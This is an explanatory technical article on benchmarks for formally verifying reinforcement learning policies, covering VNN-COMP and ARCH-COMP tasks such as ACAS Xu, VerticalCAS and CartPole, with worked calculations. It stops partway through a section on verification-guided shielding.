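# Benchmark environments for verifying safe reinforcement learning agents: the tasks, what each reveals, and what they leave untested

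## What a verification benchmark contains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a number, the reward. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) formalises this as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The policy, which control engineers call a controller, maps what the agent observes to an action, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. In most current work the policy is a neural network.

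A policy can earn a high reward and still fail in states that rarely come up. Trial runs cannot rule this out, because each run follows one path and a continuous state space contains infinitely many. Verification tools instead attempt a mathematical proof that covers every state in a specified set. Researchers compare these tools on verification benchmarks, which have four parts. The environment is the simulated task, with its states, rules of motion and rewards. The policy is already trained, and its weights are frozen. The property is the statement to prove, which specifies a set of inputs or starting states and a condition that must hold for all of them. The fourth part is a rule for scoring each tool's verdict.

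A training benchmark has no property to verify. It supplies an environment in which a researcher trains a policy, and the published result is the average reward over a number of test runs. A policy that crashes from one starting position in ten thousand may have almost the same average as one that never crashes. Some suites also return a cost, which counts safety violations, but this too comes from test runs. A verification benchmark also differs in that it evaluates the verification tool rather than the policy. An unsafe policy therefore makes a good verification task, as does a network that was never trained by reinforcement learning. Several standard controllers come from behaviour cloning, which is supervised training to imitate an existing controller.

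Two yearly competitions maintain large collections of such tasks. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020, tests tools on neural networks in isolation. Its 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. Its category for Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS) places the network in a control loop with the equations of a car, a pendulum or an aircraft. In 2026, its eighth year, the category had four tools and 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Much of VNN-COMP is unrelated to reinforcement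 learning (image classifiers make up a large share), but the same tools and definitions apply to policies.

### Checking a single decision

Step-wise verification examines one decision of the policy and ignores what happens afterwards. Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y the set of unsafe outputs. Any x in X with f(x) in Y is a counterexample and falsifies the property. The property is verified if no counterexample exists.

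Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that steers by lidar, a laser distance sensor. Its network returns three scores, y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. If an obstacle is directly ahead, X contains the sensor reading for that situation and every reading within a small distance of it, to allow for sensor noise. Y contains every output in which y₀ is at least as large as both y₁ and y₂. The property is false if any reading in X sends the robot forward. The environment guides the choice of X and Y, but the tool never computes where the robot goes next.

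One way to settle the question is to search for a counterexample, either by solving the network's equations together with the constraints X and Y or by following gradients towards unsafe outputs. The other is to compute an over-approximation, a set R that is guaranteed to contain f(x) for every x in X but is usually larger than the true set of outputs. If R and Y have no point in common, no input in X can produce an unsafe output, and the property is verified. If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in X produces an unsafe output, so the property is falsified and any input in X is a counterexample. If R only partly overlaps Y, the verdict is unknown, because the overlap may or may not contain real outputs of the network. The verdict is also unknown if the tool runs out of time.

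Some tools look for all the inputs for which the policy chooses an unsafe action, rather than just one counterexample. They compute this set, called the unsafe preimage, or enclose it in a larger one.

A verification tool is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, aims at both. Its developers state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that its output bounds always over-approximate and that it reaches a true or false result, given enough time, for networks built from ReLU units. (ReLU is the function that returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise.) SuperSimple,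 a deliberately plain tool in the 2026 competition, is incomplete. It tries a gradient search, then a bound on the outputs, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the query. SobolBox is unsound, as its developer says, because it estimates the range of outputs from sampled inputs and can miss unsafe outputs.

### A small example of an unknown verdict

For example, a network with one input a and two identical hidden neurons has the output y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a), which is always 0. If X is the interval [−1, 1] and Y contains every y of at least 0.6, no input in X produces an output in Y, so the property is true.

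Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute an over-approximation, carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation. Each neuron has an output in [0, 1]. The lower bound of their difference is the first neuron's smallest value minus the second's largest, and the upper bound is the first's largest value minus the second's smallest, which gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. This interval overlaps Y, so the verdict is unknown. The interval is too wide because the method doesn't track that the two neurons always agree, and so allows for one being 1 while the other is 0.

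Splitting the input range recovers some of the lost precision. On [−1, 0] both neurons return 0, so the bound on y is exactly 0. On [0, 1] the bound is still [−1, 1], but splitting that interval at 0.5 shrinks the bound to [−0.5, 0.5] on each half. The property is now verified because the bound on y stays below 0.6 on every piece.

The number of pieces needed depends on how close the unsafe set lies to the true output. In the positive half of the range, a piece of width w always yields the bound [−w, w], so an unsafe set that began at 0.01 would require more than a hundred pieces. If every y above 0 counted as unsafe, no finite number would be enough. It works better here to split on whether each ReLU is active. An inactive ReLU outputs 0, and an active one outputs a. In the active case the expression becomes a − a, which algebra reduces to 0, so both cases are verified for any threshold.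 Bounding each neuron by straight lines in a instead of by constants also helps. With the best choice of lines, this yields [−0.5, 0.5] on all of [−1, 1] without any split.

The strongest current tools combine linear bounds with repeated splitting, a scheme known as branch and bound. One of them, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds from the same family but never splits, settled 1,551. The comparison is rough because α,β-CROWN also ran on a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not.

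### Why the cost grows with the network

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Within one combination the network is a linear function and the question is easy. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this case-splitting for a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to work through. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that postpones the splits. It first solves the linear part of the problem and derives bounds on the neurons' inputs. These bounds often show that a neuron is always active or always inactive over X, so it needs no split.

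No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for all networks would also give a fast method for a large class of problems that have none known. A VNN-COMP benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester illustrates this connection by turning random 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables, with three terms joined by "or" in each clause, and the task is to find values that make every clause true. For v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second rises above 0 whenever some input is neither 0 nor 1. The network can therefore produce a 1 on the first output and a 0 on the second exactly when the formula has a solution.

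*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. Such results concern the worst case, and many large instances are easy, but verifiers do time out in practice. When Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 timed out.

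### Checking the policy together with its environment

A policy can pass every step-wise check and still crash the robot, because small errors may add up over a long run or the robot may arrive at a state from which no action helps. Conversely, a step-wise check can find a counterexample at a state that the robot never reaches. Closed-loop verification addresses both problems by including the equations of the environment.

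In the AINNCS category, the environment has the form ẋ(t) = g(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, u is the action and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Most of the controllers read the state at fixed intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and keep their output constant in between, which is called sample-and-hold. A closed-loop property is defined by a set X₀ of starting states, a time horizon T and a target region. An "avoid" property holds if no trajectory starting in X₀ enters an unsafe set U at any time up to T. A "reach" property holds if every trajectory starting in X₀ enters a goal set G by time T or, in some tasks, is in G at time T itself. A requirement to stay within certain limits is an avoid property in which U is everything outside them.

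To prove such a property, a tool computes a set that encloses the reachable set, meaning all states the system can be in at a given time after starting anywhere in X₀. It bounds the network's outputs over the current set of states, propagates that set through the equations of motion to the next sampling time, and repeats. An avoid property is verified if the enclosure never touches U. A reach property is verified if the whole enclosure lies inside G at one suitable time. Because each later step starts from an overestimate, the excess tends to grow with the horizon, and the tool can return "unknown" for a safe policy.

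A single trajectory that enters the unsafe region refutes an avoid property, but an ordinary simulation does not quite prove that one exists, because it only approximates the motion numerically. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, therefore starts by simulating random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed enclosures before returning "falsified".

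All this requires equations that match the real system or at least bound its behavior. Step-wise verification is the more mature of the two approaches, largely because it needs no such model.

### The files a tool receives

For step-wise tasks, two files define the problem. An ONNX file holds the network: its layers, weights and number types. A VNN-LIB file holds the property, written as inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. For the robot, it would list a lower and an upper limit for each sensor value, and the two conditions y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂. These inequalities describe a counterexample, so a solver result of "satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists and the property is falsified, while "unsatisfiable" means that the property is verified.

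*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps in the original format. It had no formal grammar, so solvers came to accept incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output. It also had no way to specify the type of number a proof should cover. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which computers round, but many solvers treat them as exact real numbers, so a proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the one that actually runs. In version 2.0, whoever writes a query declares the number type, and choosing "real" explicitly permits this mismatch.

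Neither file has a place for the system's dynamics, so cersyve, a VNN-COMP benchmark, builds them and the control policy into the network itself. The AINNCS organisers instead publish each task's equations, initial set and specification alongside the controller.

### Scoring a verdict

The ARCH-COMP report lists each tool's result on each task (verified, falsified or unknown) and the tool's running time in seconds, but it does not rank the tools.

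VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct "verified" or "falsified", nothing for an unknown or a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect verdict. A tool that guessed would have to be right more than 93.75 per cent of the time to gain points on average. The organisers then scale the totals so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, however many instances the benchmark has. Since they usually do not know the right answer, a tool that returns "falsified" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. From 2026 its input must satisfy the property file's constraints exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, under which two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct.

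Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the main track. α,β-CROWN had one, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor showing to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. These counts probably understate false proofs, because a tool is penalized for a wrong "verified" only if somebody finds a counterexample. Two of the benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. Manino's 3-SAT networks come with known answers, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, and SoundnessBench contains instances with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual searches.

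## Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, recommends turns, and its networks are the oldest standard test for neural network verifiers. Engineers computed the underlying policy by dynamic programming, not deep reinforcement learning. They modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities and calculated the expected cost of every action in every state. The resulting table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified avionics hardware. Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016). The networks are much smaller but only approximate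 the table, and they also return an answer for every state between its entries, so verification has to cover those states too.

The prototype that *Reluplex* tested has 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The networks all have the same five inputs:

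- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship), in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- the ownship's speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The 300 neurons are in six layers. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are at 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns at 3. Lower scores are better, so the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

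### The ten properties

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its input set X contains every input with

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- ψ ≥ 3.10
- ownship speed ≥ 980
- intruder speed ≥ 960

For all of these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

Property 3 is a step-wise property, and it implies little about the flight that follows, as a rough calculation shows. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time. A proof of property 3 therefore shows that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in this situation, but not that the aircraft avoids a collision.

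The other nine properties have the same form. When the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed threshold (property 1) and must never be the highest of the five (property 2). Property 4 repeats property 3 for an intruder that flies ahead of the ownship in the same direction but more slowly. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and property 9 requires a strong left turn for a nearby intruder even if the previous advisory was weak right. Properties 6 and 10 require "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. When the vertical separation is large, property 7 rules out strong turns, and property 8 allows only "clear of conflict" or continuing an earlier weak left.

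VNN-COMP checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 instances.

### From days to two minutes

*Reluplex* extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a later adaptation to convolutional networks, summarises the central idea as letting the input and output of a ReLU disagree temporarily, then repairing the disagreement. For example, the solver might find values that satisfy all the linear constraints but give a neuron an input of −2 and an output of 1, although ReLU(−2) is 0. It then changes one of the two values and solves the linear part again. It splits a neuron only if such repairs fail. This allowed *Reluplex* to handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

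According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original running times for verifying ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance, and three of the seven tools solved them all.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Settled, out of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 186 |
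| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 185 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 183 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 161 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 110 |

SobolBox, which relies on sampling, also had one incorrect result. In the 47 falsified instances, the prototype networks actually violate the stated properties.

A benchmark can no longer rank tools that solve it completely. Marzari and colleagues compared running times on ACAS Xu property 1 and found that many tools performed similarly. The tools scaled differently on policies for CartPole, Lunar Lander and a formation-flight task, where methods that propagate bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. One likely reason for the similar performance on ACAS Xu is that each network has only five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, so a tool can cut the input region into small boxes until even fairly loose bounds are good enough.

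The 2025 competition results fit this finding. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT score almost the same on ACAS Xu, but on cersyve, a benchmark that builds the dynamics of control tasks into the network, they settled 12, 10 and 8 of the 12 instances. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites the networks in old instances so that fewer neurons are always active or always inactive over X. Each network still computes the same function, but a tool must consider more cases to verify it. nnenum settled every original ACAS Xu instance but only 24 of the 220 in Relusplitter, while α,β-CROWN settled 171. Relusplitter also draws on three image benchmarks, so ACAS Xu alone does not account for the drop. Still, a perfect score on the original 186 ACAS Xu instances is weak evidence that a tool will work well on other networks, even small ones.

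### VerticalCAS: adding the motion of the aircraft

VerticalCAS recommends climbs and descents instead of turns. The version in ARCH-COMP is a closed-loop task, so the tools have to follow the aircraft over several seconds. (Researchers also use VerticalCAS for step-wise tests of tools that compute unsafe preimages.)

The intruder flies level towards the ownship, which keeps a constant horizontal speed. Three numbers describe the geometry: h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (negative when the intruder is below); v, the ownship's climb rate (negative when it is descending); and τ, the seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

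VerticalCAS uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each takes h, v and τ as inputs, has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, and returns nine scores. Here the advisory with the highest score becomes the new advisory. The pilot then chooses an acceleration, expressed in terms of g (32.2 ft/s²), from a short list that depends on the advisory.

| Advisory | Meaning | Accelerations open to the pilot |
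|---|---|---|
| COC | clear of conflict | −g/8, 0, g/8 |
| DNC | do not climb | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| DND | do not descend | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| DES1500 | descend at 1,500 or more | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| CL1500 | climb at 1,500 or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| SDES1500, SDES2500 | strengthen descent to 1,500 or 2,500 | −g/3 |
| SCL1500, SCL2500 | strengthen climb to 1,500 or 2,500 | g/3 |

If an advisory other than COC repeats and the climb rate already complies with it, the acceleration is 0. The target rates must be in feet per minute, not feet per second as Sasaki and colleagues write, because 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound. A rate of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second.

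With a the chosen acceleration and a time step of one second, the state changes as follows:

- h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − a(k)/2
- v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k)
- τ(k+1) = τ(k) − 1

The new advisory replaces the old one and selects the network for the next step. The 2026 report has a plus sign in the equation for τ. This is probably a misprint, since the report describes τ as falling by one each second and the 2020 edition has a minus sign.

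The initial set has h between −133 and −129 feet, τ = 25 and COC as the previous advisory. The climb rate takes one of four values: −19.5, −22.5, −25.5 or −28.5 feet per second. The ownship is therefore about 130 feet above the intruder's altitude and descending towards it. The property requires h to be above 100 feet or below −100 feet after each of the first 10 steps, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses.

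### What the tools concluded

Because the pilot can choose among several accelerations, the number of possible flights grows with every step. The organisers therefore allow two simplified versions of the task. In one, the pilot always takes the middle acceleration on the list. In the other, the pilot always takes the worst one, which brings the ownship closer to the intruder.

CORA and CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop tool built on α,β-CROWN, give the same results on all eight cases. With the middle acceleration, the starts at −19.5 and −22.5 are verified, and those at −25.5 and −28.5 are falsified. With the worst acceleration, only −19.5 is verified. JuliaReach has results only for the middle acceleration, and all four match those of the other two tools. The fourth tool, immrax, has no results for this task.

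Every run took less than half a second, but CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for discrete time with several networks, so their developers wrote custom algorithms. CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores at each step and checks whether one advisory has the highest score for every state in the current set. If so, a single acceleration applies to the whole set, and the tool does not have to follow several branches.

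An earlier tool, VenMAS, handled the full task, including every pilot choice. It translates the networks, equations and choices into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) records that VenMAS verified the −19.5 case and falsified the other three. The ownship is inside the 100-foot band at step 3 only for −22.5, during steps 2 to 4 for −25.5, and during steps 2 to 5 for −28.5. These verdicts match the worst-acceleration results of 2026, which was not certain in advance because the acceleration that looks worst at each step need not produce the worst flight overall.

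In the same 2020 report, NNV classed all four climb rates as unsafe under both simplified strategies. This conflicts with VenMAS's proof of safety for −19.5.

### Working the falsified starts by hand

The arithmetic is simple enough to check without a network. The calculation below uses only the equations and acceleration lists in the competition reports, but the reports do not include it.

The start h = −129, v = −25.5 belongs to the initial set. The strongest upward acceleration on any list is g/3, or 10.73 ft/s². If the pilot applies it from the first second, then

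- h(1) = −129 + 25.5 − 5.37 = −108.9, and v(1) = −25.5 + 10.73 = −14.8
- h(2) = −108.9 + 14.8 − 5.37 = −99.5

The property fails at step 2 by half a foot, and no other advisory on the list could have met it from this start. At the second step, h(2) = h(0) − 2v(0) − 1.5a(0) − 0.5a(1), so any weaker upward acceleration brings h closer to zero. Passing the intruder's altitude and clearing it on the other side would require h above 100, but the strongest downward acceleration only gives h(2) = −56.5. The verdict therefore could not have been "verified" for any network.

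The same formula works for the other climb rates. The next table shows the value of h closest to zero at any whole second, starting from h = −129, if the pilot accelerates upwards at a constant rate until the descent stops.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | g/4 (worst choice) | 7g/24 (middle choice) | g/3 (strongest available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | −106.1 | −108.8 | −111.5 |
| −22.5 | −97.7 | −102.8 | −105.5 |
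| −25.5 | −88.7 | −94.8 | −99.5 |
| −28.5 | −79.4 | −85.8 | −91.8 |

The first two columns of results match all eight verdicts of CORA and CROWN-Reach, which verified the cases with values below −100 and falsified those with values above it. The value for −22.5 with g/4, −97.725, also matches the one VenMAS reported in its counterexample.

At −28.5, the property cannot hold from any starting point in the initial set, because even from −133 the strongest climb gives only h(2) = −97.5. At −25.5, it is impossible only in the highest half foot of the range, above about −129.5. VenMAS's counterexample at −25.5 starts from −133, where a climb at g/3 would have stayed outside the band, so the networks and the pilot model matter for that flight. But a better network could not have changed the overall verdict, because the property must hold from every starting point.

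The proofs at −19.5, and at −22.5 with the middle acceleration, show that the networks call for an upward acceleration immediately over the full range of starting altitudes, because a one-second delay would violate the property. If the first advisory at −19.5 had been "clear of conflict" and the pilot had taken the middle option, an acceleration of 0, h(1) would be −109.5, and even an acceleration of g/3 in the next second would give h(2) = −95.4.

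Neither verdict shows whether the aircraft would come dangerously close. The benchmark defines a near mid-air collision as less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, but the property includes only the vertical condition. The start at −25.5 fails at step 2, when the intruder is still 23 seconds away horizontally. With the strongest climb, the ownship is outside the band again one second later. In the verified cases, the property ends at step 10, when τ is 15, so the proof stops 15 seconds before the two aircraft meet.

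## CartPole, Lunar Lander, formation flight and robot navigation: checking one decision at a time

The policies for CartPole, Lunar Lander, Dubins rejoin and two robot navigation tasks were trained by trial and error in a simulator. That makes them reinforcement learning agents in the usual sense, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which reproduce a table that engineers had already computed. The policies are usually checked one decision at a time.

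CartPole and Lunar Lander come from Gym, a library of training environments that OpenAI released in 2016. In CartPole, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart that moves along a short track. The policy observes the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, all of which are positive to the right. Fifty times a second, the policy must push the cart either left or right with a fixed force. A run fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. A typical safety property requires the policy to push right whenever the pole is leaning and falling to the right.

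In Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft descends to a landing pad. The policy receives eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the craft's angle and angular velocity, and one flag per leg that is 1 when the leg touches the ground. The four actions are to fire the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. A run fails if the craft's body hits the ground or the craft drifts sideways out of the frame. A safety property might require the policy to fire the main engine whenever the craft is low and falling fast.

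Dubins rejoin is a formation-flight task from SafeRL, a suite of aerospace environments. A Dubins vehicle is a simple model of an aircraft or car that moves forwards in two dimensions and can turn only gradually. The policy flies a wingman that must take up a position near a lead aircraft. Its inputs are the leader's position and the motion of both aircraft, and its output is a combination of turn and speed change from a fixed list. A run fails if the wingman collides with the leader, strays too far away or runs out of time.

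### RL Benchmarks in VNN-COMP

Veena Krish of Stony Brook University added these three tasks to VNN-COMP in 2022 as a single benchmark called RL Benchmarks. Its networks are small, with 129 to 512 neurons, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). The networks come from research on closed-loop robustness, which required solving the same step-wise problem repeatedly.

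The property is that bounded sensor noise does not change the policy's action. Each instance starts from one state and the action the policy chooses there. X contains every observation within a fixed distance of that state, and a counterexample is any observation in X that leads to a different action. CartPole has only one other action, but Lunar Lander has three, so its unsafe set Y is a disjunction of three conditions, one for each alternative scoring at least as high as the original action.

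This is a robustness property, and it does not show whether the original action was good. A policy that always pushed the cart to the right would pass every such query, but would drop the pole from an upright start within about ten steps, or a fifth of a second. A good policy must fail some of these queries because it has to switch between left and right somewhere, and close to the switching point even a tiny error changes the action. If the pole is almost balanced there, either push may be fine. Marzari and colleagues point out that robustness and safety can coincide in a step-wise check, but this requires a state where every alternative action is unsafe.

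Four of the ten tools run on RL Benchmarks (α,β-CROWN, VeriNet, MN-BaB and PeregriNN) solved the same 296 instances, verifying 193 and falsifying 103. Two others, nnenum and Marabou (the successor to Reluplex), each missed only two of these. The organisers still awarded a bonus for speed that year, but treated all times below one second as equal. α,β-CROWN was among the fastest on all 296 instances and nnenum on 283, which suggests that most queries took the leading tools about a second or less. The top six tools scored within 2 per cent of each other.

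RL Benchmarks is not among the 25 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 edition or the 30 that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. In both years, every benchmark up for selection received at least one vote from the tool teams and therefore counted towards the scores, so RL Benchmarks was evidently not up for selection. Neither report gives a reason, but six tools were nearly tied on the benchmark in 2022, so it had little left to measure. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ACAS Xu is just as easy for the best tools, yet it was unscored in 2022 and is now in the main track.

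The competition's 2026 main track still includes control tasks: ACAS Xu, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a neural controller provably stabilises a quadrotor whose motion is approximated by a small network. Research papers, including the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, still use the CartPole, Lunar Lander and Dubins rejoin policies.

### A CartPole query by hand

A toy policy without hidden layers is enough to show how such a query works. Suppose the score for "push right" minus the score for "push left" is

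0.1x + 0.5v + 8θ + 1.5ω

so that the policy pushes right when this number is positive and left when it is negative. The query covers all states with

- θ between 0.05 and 0.10
- ω between 0 and 0.2
- x and v between −0.5 and 0.5

The pole leans about 3 to 6 degrees to the right and is not swinging back, so the property forbids a push to the left.

All four coefficients are positive, so the score is lowest when every variable is at the bottom of its range. The minimum is −0.05 − 0.25 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.10. This is above zero, so the policy never pushes left in X, which verifies the property.

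If v ranges from −1 to 1 instead, the minimum falls to −0.05 − 0.50 + 0.40 + 0 = −0.15, and the state x = −0.5, v = −1, θ = 0.05, ω = 0 is a counterexample. The same policy fails the check whenever the range includes velocities below −0.7 metres per second.

Tools based on linear bounds treat a real network in much the same way. They construct a linear function that never exceeds the network's score on X, then find its minimum, which lies at a corner of the box.

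### Whether the push is a fault

The policy does push left in the counterexample state, but checking whether this endangers the pole requires adding the physics. The figures below follow from Gym's equations of motion with the standard settings: a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole 1 metre long, and 0.02 seconds per step.

| | v | θ | ω | Score | Next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | −1.00 | 0.050 | 0.00 | −0.15 | left |
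| After one step | −1.20 | 0.050 | 0.31 | 0.21 | right |
| After two steps | −1.00 | 0.056 | 0.03 | −0.06 | left |

The push to the left sets the pole rotating to the right, and the push to the right one step later cancels nearly all of that rotation. After both pushes, the pole leans by 0.056 radians, about a quarter of the limit. The forbidden action doesn't topple the pole on its own, though two steps don't show that the pole stays up indefinitely.

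It may even be the better action. The cart is moving left at 1 metre per second and is 1.9 metres from the end of its permitted range. Stopping it takes a series of pushes to the right, each of which tips the pole to the left. A policy that first lets the pole lean further to the right can then brake for longer. The property was written with only the pole in mind, but the cart's position and speed also matter in this state.

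Conversely, a "verified" verdict does not show that the policy can keep the pole up. The policy that always pushes right satisfies both versions of the property, for any range of speeds. Whether the pole falls depends on later steps, which only a closed-loop check of CartPole includes.

### Finding all the unsafe inputs

One counterexample is little evidence of how common the problem is. For the toy policy and the wider range of speeds, all the inputs that lead to a push to the left lie in the corner of the box where the score is negative. That corner takes up 1/576 of the volume, or about 0.17 per cent, so a test of 100 random states from the box would miss it 84 per cent of the time.

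This set is the unsafe preimage. Tools that compute one usually approximate it with a collection of simple regions. Coverage is the share of the unsafe preimage that lies inside these regions, and error is the share of the regions that is safe. In the toy case, the largest box that fits inside the unsafe corner has zero error but only 9.5 per cent coverage. The smallest box that encloses the corner has 100 per cent coverage but 94 per cent error. A tool can do better only by using more regions or more flexible shapes.

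A single flat boundary separates left from right in the toy policy. In a ReLU network, the boundary bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, so the exact preimage can have very many flat-sided pieces. Computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem like 3-SAT, where even finding one is hard. Exact methods tend to produce so many pieces that they run out of memory.

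PREMAP is sound but incomplete. It uses linear bounds to find regions where every input is provably unsafe, but stops before finding them all. ε-ProVe also gives up some soundness. It repeatedly splits the input range, tests random samples in each piece, and accepts a piece when all its samples agree, so its result holds with high probability rather than certainty. RF-ProVe is a newer probabilistic method. Marzari and colleagues compare these methods on four tasks, including VerticalCAS (VCAS).

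| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352.21 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 |
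| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, which has only three inputs, the exact method took an hour and three quarters, and RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds. Most of that gain comes from leaving part of the unsafe set unmapped, not from the switch to probabilities. PREMAP leaves 9 per cent of the set unmapped and is already about 500 times faster than the exact method, with no error. RF-ProVe is another 43 times faster than PREMAP.

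The coverage figures cluster just above 90 per cent on VCAS and just above 75 per cent on CartPole and Lunar Lander, so the tools probably ran until they reached a preset target, which would make time the fairer comparison. ε-ProVe took less than half as long as RF-ProVe on CartPole and about a fifth as long on Lunar Lander. RF-ProVe's clearest advantage is on Dubins rejoin, where it covered 90 per cent of the unsafe set in 66 seconds, while PREMAP took almost 11 minutes to cover 79 per cent.

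How much the gaps matter depends on the use. If engineers want to know where to collect more training data, three quarters of the unsafe set is enough. If they want a warning system that takes over in unsafe states, a 0.3 per cent error causes only a few false alarms, but with 75 per cent coverage, a quarter of the unsafe inputs trigger no alarm. Such a system instead needs a set of inputs that is provably safe, so that it can treat all others as possibly unsafe.

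### Particle World and Mapless Navigation

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind for two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves around a flat arena towards a target, in one of five layouts picked at random. Its network has eight inputs, all scaled to between 0 and 1:

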